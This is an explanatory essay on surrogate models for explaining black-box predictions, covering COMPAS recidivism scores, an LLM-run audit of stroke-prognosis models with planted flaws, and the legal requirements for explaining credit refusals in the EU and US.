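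They first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One scored whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, giving 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. Of the 16 features the mimic received, it gave importance to the eight that the police say they used and none to the eight they say they did not use, which include race and sex. So a surrogate fitted only to records can sometimes identify a black box's inputs, at least when the records contain all of them.

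The mimic's typical error in predicting COMPAS scores was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, enough to turn a low score into a medium one. A linear model had an error of 2.11 and a random forest 2.02, so the more flexible model was hardly any better. Adding 3,000 people reduced the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses information that helps predict reoffending but is absent from the records, both models should tend to make larger errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, with 95% confidence. For the other three scores they studied, it was close to zero.

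That weakness also applies to the comparison by race, in which the mimic gave black defendants higher risk, and white defendants lower risk, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes might reflect historical discrimination. They also found that the mimic, unlike the outcome model, predicts low risk at ages 18 and 19.

This conflicts with the reconstruction by Rudin and her co-authors, in which age contributes most for the youngest defendants. The two surrogates also differ on prior crimes, which have a clear effect in the mimic but only a weak one in the reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues object that a mimic will use age to make up for any missing survey answers that correlate with age, so its age curve may be quite different from COMPAS's. The objection is sound, but their own method avoids the problem only if several assumptions about COMPAS are true. Also,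 only 3% of the people in the data are between 18 and 20.

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) trains boosted trees to imitate COMPAS, then applies SHAP to the trees to look for discrimination. When comparing a defendant with a low COMPAS score to one with a higher score, the trees ranked the first as lower risk 83% of the time. The SHAP values explain the trees' outputs, but whether they also explain COMPAS depends on whether the trees use the same features as COMPAS.

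### How much equally good surrogates can differ

Race may have a large weight in a single surrogate only because its builder chose that surrogate over others that fit as well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose looking at all the models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. They call this set a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

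For each model, they measure its reliance on a variable:

reliance = average error with the variable scrambled / average error with the variable intact

To scramble race, for example, one gives each defendant the recorded race of another defendant chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the model's error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means the error doubles. The lowest and highest reliance values in the Rashomon set show the least and the most a good model can rely on the variable.

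Fisher and colleagues applied this to a broad, flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. The table of errors above shows why a range is more informative than one model. Boosted trees that ignore race have a lower error (0.520) than the linear model that uses it (0.562), so anyone who accepts the linear model as a good imitation of COMPAS would also have to accept the trees.

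The range includes COMPAS's own reliance on race only if at least one good surrogate in the class relies on race as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues state this assumption, but no one can check it without access to COMPAS. They correctly describe scrambling as an intervention, but it changes the surrogates' inputs. An experiment on COMPAS would require scrambling the inputs to COMPAS itself.

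*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) reports a similar exercise with logistic models and decision trees. It found good models of both kinds that do not rely on race, and race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not. The paper offers this as a reply to ProPublica, but its models predict reoffending, not COMPAS scores. They show that one can predict reoffending without race, but they don't show how COMPAS predicts it.

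More records of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity, because race, age and criminal history would still be correlated. A better test would run COMPAS on pairs of made-up defendants who differ in one answer. The invented lender's postcode rule failed that kind of test. Northpointe says every agency using its software has full access to the risk variables and scoring process, so an agency could presumably run this test even though a journalist can't.

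### Rudin's argument against the word "explanation"

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses COMPAS to make a general argument against explaining black boxes with surrogates. She begins by claiming that such explanations "must be wrong", reasoning that if a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box.

This claim is too strong for all surrogates. The exact decision trees that Vidal and colleagues built match a random forest on every input, but many are too large to read. Her reasoning works better for surrogates that people can understand. If one of those were perfect, there would be no technical reason to keep the original, though there could be a commercial one. Northpointe describes COMPAS as a logistic regression on a few transformed variables, so an outsider might one day reproduce it exactly,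 and the company would still have a reason to keep its version secret. A model that is wrong in places can also still explain, since many philosophers think that some false models do.

Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. But anyone who can see both outputs can disregard the surrogate when the two disagree. The cases where they agree are more worrying, because the surrogate may have reached the same output for a different reason.

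Her more important point is that a surrogate can match a black box's outputs while using different features. Her example is a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well with a rule based on race. Used as an explanation, that rule might falsely imply that the model predicts a defendant's arrest because they are black.

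The postcode rule for the invented lender had the same flaw, but it is unclear whether ProPublica's regression does. Rudin says that ProPublica's model "was not truly an 'explanation' for COMPAS", and she is right that the regression cannot show that COMPAS depends on race. Her evidence shows that COMPAS need not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. It doesn't rule out such a dependence, because the missing survey answers could produce one.

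Rudin proposes to "stop calling approximations to black box model predictions *explanations*" and to call them "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends". These names suit ProPublica's regression and Tan and colleagues' mimic, which both describe patterns in existing scores. They suit LIME less well, because its weights come from experiments on the black box and "trend" would understate what those weights can show about causes.

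The age curve is also hard to classify. Rudin and her co-authors fitted it to COMPAS's outputs, but they intended it to recover a term in the actual formula. If they are right, it explains part of each score. They support this with the company's documentation and with assumptions about who has the lowest possible score. The phrase "summary of predictions" describes neither their aim nor their evidence.

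### Interpretable models instead of surrogates

Rudin mainly recommends replacing black boxes with models that people can read from the start. She argues that simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy when the records have meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Tan and colleagues' results on reoffending in Broward County support her. A linear model and a random forest each ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 73% of the time, and the team's transparent models did so 74% to 75% of the time.

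One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts arrest if any of three conditions holds:

- the defendant is male and aged 19 or 20;
- the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences; or
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

Rudin says that a three-rule model like this is as accurate as COMPAS. She and her co-authors don't recommend using this one, but they point out that anyone can see what it does and object to it. Someone might object, for example, that it treats men and women differently.

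A readable model also makes errors easier to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found a mistake on his form but could not show that it had affected the score, because the formula was secret. A surrogate with a typical error of 2 points would not have helped him show this.

Rudin also argues that COMPAS needs so many inputs that mistakes are likely. If a typist gets 1% of answers wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. That overstates the risk to any particular score. The violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items, as Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged, so the chance of an error among them is about 23%, which is still high for a decision about someone's freedom.

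An interpretable rule can still produce racial disparities. Rudin and her co-authors tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, because the black defendants in the data were younger on average. The rule's advantage is that everyone can see where the disparity comes from and argue about whether using age is fair.

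### What a summary can reveal

A county can replace COMPAS with a readable model, but a defendant or a journalist can't. For them, a surrogate fitted to public records may be the only way to study the score, and it can reveal something important without identifying a cause. If black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with the same age, record and later behavior, the public has reason to care, whether the difference comes from race itself, questions about employment or something else.

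Tan and colleagues include race in their mimic even when the original model may not use it. They argue that leaving race out of a model does not remove a racial pattern from its scores, because the pattern spreads across correlated features such as income and education, where it is harder to detect. Under this approach, a race effect in the surrogate is a sign of a disparity to investigate, not evidence that the black box has race as an input.

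Even a summary can mislead if its comparisons are too coarse. ProPublica's figure compares people in the same age band, but the band from 25 to 45 includes people whose scores differ a good deal because of age. A county that wanted to reduce the disparity would also need to know its cause. Dropping the questions about employment would help if they cause the disparity, but not if age does.

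## Stroke prognosis: surrogate models written by a language model

Outsiders cannot submit made-up defendants to COMPAS, so they have to infer its workings from old records. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn about a medical model when it can run the model on any input. The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. It examined 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and for each one it wrote a surrogate, a list of faults, and a list of surprising relationships. Liu and Yang could grade the lists of faults because they had planted faults in most of the models.

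### The models and the audit

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin as early treatments between 1991 and 1996. The trial enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals in 36 countries (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011, *The International Stroke Trial database*). None of them received clot-dissolving drugs, so models trained on these patients reflect older stroke care.

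Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing. Each model uses 25 facts recorded on entry, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. It predicts either death within six months or "death or dependency", which also counts survivors who rely on others for daily activities. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model:

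- a logistic regression with curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke;
- an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and up to ten interactions between pairs of inputs;
- gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees;
- a neural network.

They then made three copies of each of the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy. The flaws change the model's log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the outcome happens to the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 1 lowers the risk to 27%. One copy of each model under-predicts the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup, such as patients aged 80 or over with a particular type of stroke. Another reverses the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for instance, lowers the predicted risk instead of raising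 it. The third has an implausible step, such as a drop of 1 in the log-odds for everyone older than 78.

Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, without knowing which models had flaws. Its only tool ran code that Astra wrote and returned the model's predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the tool. Astra received no patient records, so it had to make up patients to run the model on.

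Liu and Yang required every surrogate to have this form:

log-odds = constant + Σ b × input + Σ c × max(input − k, 0) + Σ d × input × another input

The first sum contains linear terms. The second contains hinge terms, which are zero until the input reaches k and then rise or fall in a straight line. The third contains product terms, which let the effect of one input depend on another. A small invented surrogate shows how they work together:

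log-odds = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.05 × max(age − 70, 0) + 2 × unconscious − 0.01 × age × unconscious

An alert 60-year-old has a score of −4 + 1.8 = −2.2, a risk of 10%. An alert 80-year-old has a score of −4 + 2.4 + 0.5 = −1.1, a risk of 25%. Being unconscious adds 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 to the score at age 60 but 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 at age 80, because the product term subtracts more at the older age.

### Fidelity, and what it cost in length

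Liu and Yang measured fidelity on the later patients' records. For comparison, they fitted a conventional 42-term surrogate to each model by regression, as a human analyst might. The table shows R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and the average gap between the surrogate's log-odds and the model's.

| Model audited | R², Astra | R², analyst | Average gap, Astra | Average gap, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
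| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

For a patient whose risk is near 50%, a gap of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points and a gap of 0.186 is about 5. Astra built its surrogates from invented patients, but they also matched the models on real ones. Their fidelity therefore can't come from correlations in a patient file, as the postcode rule's fidelity came from correlations in the invented lender's data. These scores measure only how well the surrogates describe the models' outputs.

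The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and the longest had 347. Astra was instructed to use as many terms as it needed, which is equivalent to setting the complexity penalty λ to zero in the general recipe for a surrogate. Astra's surrogate had three times as many terms as the analyst's and left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's. This is only a rough measure of the effect of the extra length, because the two surrogates also used different kinds of term and nobody asked Astra for a 42-term version.

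The number of terms a surrogate needs depends on the black box. The analyst's 42 terms reached an R² of 1.000 on a logistic regression, because the surrogate and the model had the same form. Tree-based models are harder to describe with hinges because their outputs change in jumps, and each jump takes two hinge terms. A drop of 1 after age 78, for example, is −max(age − 78, 0) + max(age − 79, 0), which is 0 up to age 78 and −1 from 79 onwards.

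A 128-term formula is probably too long to count as a simple model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) proposes a strict standard, under which a model is transparent if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". By that standard, a linear model with enough terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The smallest network Liu and Yang considered, with one layer of 8 hidden units, would have 217 weights and constants, and the longest surrogate has more terms than that.

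The count of 128 somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a pneumonia model with 56 terms as small and readable, but each of their terms is a whole graph. Astra's linear and hinge terms for age could likewise be combined into one graph. With 25 inputs and about 25 product terms in a typical surrogate, a reader would have at most about 50 separate pieces to understand. Someone with an afternoon to study them could manage that, but it is still far more than a doctor could keep in mind with a patient waiting. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance.

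A shorter surrogate might not help people find faults either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

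All eight clean models were also about equally accurate. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, each model gave the first a higher risk about 79% of the time. A hospital could follow Rudin's advice and use the logistic regression without losing accuracy or needing a surrogate.

### Finding what the outputs depend on

The planted flaws test more directly whether an auditor can identify what drives a model's outputs, because Liu and Yang know how much each flaw changes the output. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). It audited each flawed model three times and the three audits always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models. Liu and Yang give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest reversal, that of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) in one logistic regression.

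Astra could find the flaws because its queries were interventions in Woodward's sense. For example, an auditor can submit two patient records that differ only in whether the patient is drowsy, and compare the predictions. Such tests support causal claims about the model.

These claims describe only the relation between inputs and outputs. Liu and Yang put each flaw in a separate piece of code that adjusted the model's answer after the model calculated it. Someone with query access could discover that the predictions fall after age 78, but not whether the drop came from the trained model or the added code, because the answer to every query would be the same either way.

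An earlier experiment on simulated patients also suggests that Astra succeeded by studying the models' outputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Astra small neural networks containing known relationships. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. When it could not run calculations, it could read the weights of small networks but became unreliable on a network with 3,457 weights. In the stroke study, access to the weights raised the mean R² for the two clean neural networks only from 0.947 to 0.951.

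Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script that searched for the three kinds of flaw using queries alone, and it did better than Astra, finding all 24. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, and the flaws were large. The study therefore doesn't show whether Astra would find small flaws or kinds that nobody had mentioned, which is where it would be most useful.

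### False alarms

Astra reported 1,132 problems in all, including many that Liu and Yang had not planted. They could check 1,089 of these reports on the models themselves, using a rule they had fixed in advance. For most kinds of problem, the rule required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds on the model's average behaviour. They expected at most 10% of the checked reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

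Liu and Yang then sorted the failures into groups, using categories they chose after seeing the results:

- 412 described something that was in the model but was too small to pass. Nearly all were steps in the tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%.
- 79 were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164, or 15% of all the checkable reports, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

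The 60% figure therefore makes Astra look less truthful than it was, because tree-based models do consist of small steps, and a reviewer who lists them is unhelpful but not wrong. The 15% is more serious, because some of those reports may be true of only one invented patient whom Astra happened to examine, and others may not be true of any patient.

The order of the list helps only if the reader already knows that the model has a serious flaw. Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, but it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those 21 audits and did not exist in the model in 11. A hospital could not tell from such a list whether its model had a serious flaw. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each report with further queries before anyone reads it. This is practical because the check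 doesn't require knowing what happened to any patient.

### Relationships that held in later patients

Liu and Yang also asked Astra for every relationship in the model that a medical expert would not expect, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Such a relationship could be a discovery about stroke or noise the model picked up from its training data. Fidelity doesn't help tell them apart, since an accurate description of the model includes the noise.

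They tested each relationship on the patients who entered the trial later. A relationship held if a regression that adjusted for all the other inputs found an effect in the stated direction, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The table leaves out relationships that doctors already knew.

| Source of the relationships | Number tested | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's audits of the clean models | 601 | 68 (11%) |
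| The models' own strongest interactions | 348 | 35 (10%) |
| A regression scan of the training data | 101 | 28 (28%) |
| Pairs of inputs chosen at random | 348 | 20 (6%) |

Astra did better than random choice, but about nine in ten of its relationships did not hold. The scan's 28% isn't directly comparable, because the scan listed only its strongest candidates. Liu and Yang made the comparison fairer by discarding every relationship that failed the same test on the training data. Of those that remained, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held in later patients, a difference chance could easily explain. Excluding duplicates, 19 of Astra's relationships passed both tests, and the scan also found 16 of them.

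Even these modest results could overstate Astra's ability. The trial is famous and its data are public, so Astra may have been trained on text about its findings. This matters less for the planted flaws, which Liu and Yang had only just created.

### From the model to the disease

A relationship that holds in later patients is still only an association, so Astra's queries help explain the model but not why patients die after a stroke.

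Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show that an input can affect a model's prediction differently from how it affects the disease. They simulated hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease, trained a model to predict the disease, and applied SHAP to it. The model predicted well, but its most important input was whether a doctor had prescribed insulin, which had no effect on the disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no information about diabetes. The model also gave older patients a lower risk, although age raised the risk in the simulation, because the data covered only people in hospital and older patients were often there for other reasons.

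The model and SHAP had both worked correctly. If an auditor switched off the insulin input, the predicted risk would fall, so the prediction does depend on insulin. But a patient who stopped taking insulin for that reason could be badly harmed. Carriero and colleagues stress that a fully readable model has the same problem. Statisticians use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect.

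Caruana and colleagues describe a real case from the 1990s, in which several models learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was genuine, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A readable set of rules exposed the pattern, but the researchers needed to know about hospital practice to understand it.

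The stroke trial data can mislead in a similar way. One input to Liu and Yang's models is whether the patient took aspirin in the three days before entering the trial. Changing this input shows how a model responds to it, but may not show aspirin's effect on patients, because those already taking it probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as having heart disease. The trial tested aspirin as a treatment by assigning it at random, but the models don't receive that assignment as an input. According to Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, this trial and a similar one in China found that early aspirin left about 13 fewer patients per 1,000 dead or dependent.

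Chen and colleagues also applied 17 machine-learning methods to the two trials to find which patients benefit most from aspirin. None gave reliable results on patients held back from training. One method based on random forests scored 0.972 out of 1 for ranking patients by benefit in its training data, but 0.491 on other patients from the same trial, where guessing would score 0.5. Random assignment made the estimate of aspirin's average effect trustworthy, but it did not prevent noise from distorting estimates of how the effect varied between patients.

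### Earlier warnings about explanations in medicine

Two articles from 2021 had warned doctors not to rely on explanations of black-box models. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a surrogate model gives reasons that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction and may have no causal connection to it. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because users feel they understand the model better when they don't. They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials of medical AI rather than explanations of it.

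The stroke audits are evidence against a broad reading of the causal part of this argument, because Astra worked only from outputs yet identified the conditions that changed them in 23 of 24 flawed models. Babic and colleagues are right that such an audit doesn't reveal a model's inner workings, as the separately added flaws show. The false alarms also support their worry about ersatz understanding, since a doctor who read that a clean model had a serious fault would be confidently mistaken about it.

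Babic and colleagues make two exceptions that the study helps to assess. They suggest letting users see how a model's output changes when they vary the input, and this made Astra's audits informative. They also accept that researchers may use approximations to generate hypotheses for testing. Liu and Yang's results are consistent with this use, but a simple scan of the data worked about as well.

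The other warning came from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a prediction about one patient. Users too often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and have to rely on intuition.

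The study supports the first half of this view more than it supports Babic and colleagues' main argument. Astra's successes all concerned general behaviour, either surrogates that covered every patient or flaws that affected whole groups. Many of its failed reports described what a model did at one cut point or for one kind of patient, which is at least consistent with the second half. Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, where nobody can tell whether the model is responding to the same feature a doctor sees in a highlighted area. A doctor can judge whether a blood-sugar reading is a sensible reason for a prediction, and the inputs to the stroke models are equally familiar. Liu and Yang's results can't settle this disagreement, because programs did all the checking and no clinician used the surrogates to judge a patient's prediction.

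## Credit refusals: what the law asks an explanation to say

Nobody had a legal right to the surrogates in the stroke study, but in the European Union and the United States, a company that uses a computer model to refuse someone credit often has to tell them why. Judges and regulators have therefore had to decide what an adequate explanation contains.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an important case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer identified in the court papers as CK. The operator refused because her result in an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria was too poor.

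The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not met its duty, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling thought CK already had enough information.

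CK sued again, and the court in Vienna noticed that the company had sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, even though the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The court's expert thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also recommended providing a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the answer.

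The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company still has to explain a complicated calculation, and CK has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

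The judges also suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

### Whether a surrogate would satisfy the court

The judgment does not mention surrogates, but the word "actually" makes it harder to use one, because a surrogate's procedure is not the one the company applied. "Equal weighting" was worse than most surrogates, because it gave the wrong result for the one person it was supposed to inform. The judges said the company had to explain how its real assessment produced its result, including why that result differed from the one given by equal weighting.

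A surrogate could give the right result for CK and still mislead her about which of her data affected that result, just as the postcode rule would mislead the invented lender's applicants.

On the other hand, the judges can't have been asking for full mechanistic faithfulness, because they rejected a step-by-step description and were willing to let a national court accept a statement about how different data would change the result. A company could make such a statement truthfully without knowing any of the model's intermediate steps. In Woodward's terms, the person needs true answers to what-if questions about the model. If that reading is right, a company could use a surrogate to help find those answers, provided it checked each one on the real model before giving it to anyone.

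### The principal reasons for a US refusal

US lenders' duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant missed the passing score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. If a computer scores the application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

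Under these rules, the invented lender could not give "postcode" as a reason, however high the surrogate's fidelity.

The law is less demanding in other ways. A notice can name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and it gives lenders some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants.

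The choice of method can change the answer. Suppose a second invented lender has a secret model that works as follows:

score = income − debts² / 20

Both amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 40. An applicant who earns $45,000 and owes $20,000 scores 45 − 20 = 25, so the lender refuses her. Say that the averages are these:

| | Points for income | Points for debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
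| The applicant | 45 | −20 | 25 |
| Average of those who just passed | 50 | −8 | 42 |
| Average of all applicants | 62 | −12 | 50 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 12 points behind on debts and 5 behind on income, so debts are the main reason. But compared with all applicants, she is 8 points behind on debts and 17 behind on income, which makes income the main reason. The second comparison gives the same numbers as SHAP would if it treated the two features as independent. This lender could list both reasons, but a lender with thirty factors would probably list about four, and its choice of method could decide whether a factor appears.

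The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex models, stating that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A note added that post-hoc explanation methods, which lenders apply after the model has produced its output, only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and the bureau warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

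The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, together with a later circular on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to name factors that their models actually scored. But the bureau no longer says explicitly that a lender relying on an approximation has to check it.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks in Colorado will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes, from 1 January 2027. Without a list of the data, a customer may never find out that one of the figures was wrong, but the list does not explain the refusal.

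### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing trade association Leaseurope. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score.

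It takes some work to determine when people can start using this right. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations for this kind of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

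Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so refused borrowers probably can't rely on it until 2 December 2027.

### Why refused rather than approved?

A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused her when it could have approved her, or when it approved somebody else, rather than the whole causal history of the decision. Philosophers call such questions contrastive. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 rule for answering them. Under this rule, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a causal difference, meaning a cause of the first thing that has no counterpart in the history of the other case.

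Suppose the refused applicant, who earns $45,000 and owes $20,000, has a colleague with the same income who owes only $5,000, and a neighbour with the same debts who earns $65,000. The lender approved both of them. Her debts explain why the lender refused her and not her colleague, while her income explains why it refused her and not her neighbour. Both explanations are true, and which one is relevant depends on whom she is compared with. The two methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B disagree because they compare her with different people.

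In 2017 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. As Mittelstadt and colleagues report, Miller found that people usually ask why one event happened instead of another, and tend to ask when something seems abnormal. They don't expect a complete list of causes, and the person explaining picks one or two that suit the question and the listener. They may then argue about the choice. A refusal letter listing four factors is also selective, but it gives the applicant no way to ask a follow-up question.

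The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can deal with those that are. This makes little difference to a refused applicant, because she is usually already asking why she was refused rather than approved.

### One refusal explained two ways

If there is no colleague or neighbour to compare her with, a counterfactual explanation can supply an imaginary case: the same applicant with slightly different data, whom the lender approves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell published a method for finding one in 2018 and tried it on law-school admissions and diabetes risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the formula:

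arg min over c, max over λ, of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the applicant's real data, c is the altered data, *f* is the black box, T is the output she wants, and d measures how far c is from x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target. If f(c) differs from T, raising λ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so the solution is the candidate closest to x among those that reach the target. In practice, a computer keeps increasing λ until f(c) is close enough to T.

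The applicant with a score of 25 needs 40. She could reach it by earning $15,000 more, by paying off $10,000 of debt, or by a mixture of the two. Paying off the debt is the smallest total change, so her counterfactual explanation is "If your debts had been $10,000 and your income the same, we would have approved you."

Now suppose a builder fits a linear surrogate to the model in a small region around the applicant's data. Its weights are +1 point for each extra $1,000 of income and −2 points for each extra $1,000 of debt. She needs 15 more points, so according to the surrogate, paying off $7,500 of debt would be enough.

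| Change | Score from the surrogate | Score from the lender's model | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | Refused |
| Debts fall to $12,500 | 40 | 37.2 | Refused |
| Debts fall to $10,000 | 45 | 40 | Approved |
| Income rises to $60,000 | 40 | 40 | Approved |

If she followed the surrogate, she would pay off $7,500 and the lender would refuse her again. The surrogate is accurate for tiny changes, but each $1,000 she pays off adds fewer points as her debt shrinks, from about 2 points at $20,000 to about 1 at $10,000. The counterfactual avoids this error because it comes from running the lender's own model on the altered data.

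The surrogate also has an advantage, because she can use its two weights to estimate the effect of many small changes, including combinations of them, while the counterfactual describes only one altered application. If she can't find $10,000, she can't learn from the counterfactual what else would work.

### What a counterfactual leaves open

Whoever defines the distance d also influences which counterfactual explanation the applicant gets. Suppose the lender decides that paying off $1,000 is twice as hard as earning $1,000 more, and counts it double. Paying off $10,000 now has a distance of 20 and earning $15,000 more has a distance of 15, so the explanation changes from "owe less" to "earn more", even though the model and the applicant are the same.

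A lender could give several counterfactuals, but would still have to choose which ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that people who give explanations may select them to discourage others from contesting a decision. Similarly, a company can choose a surrogate that makes its model look better than it is.

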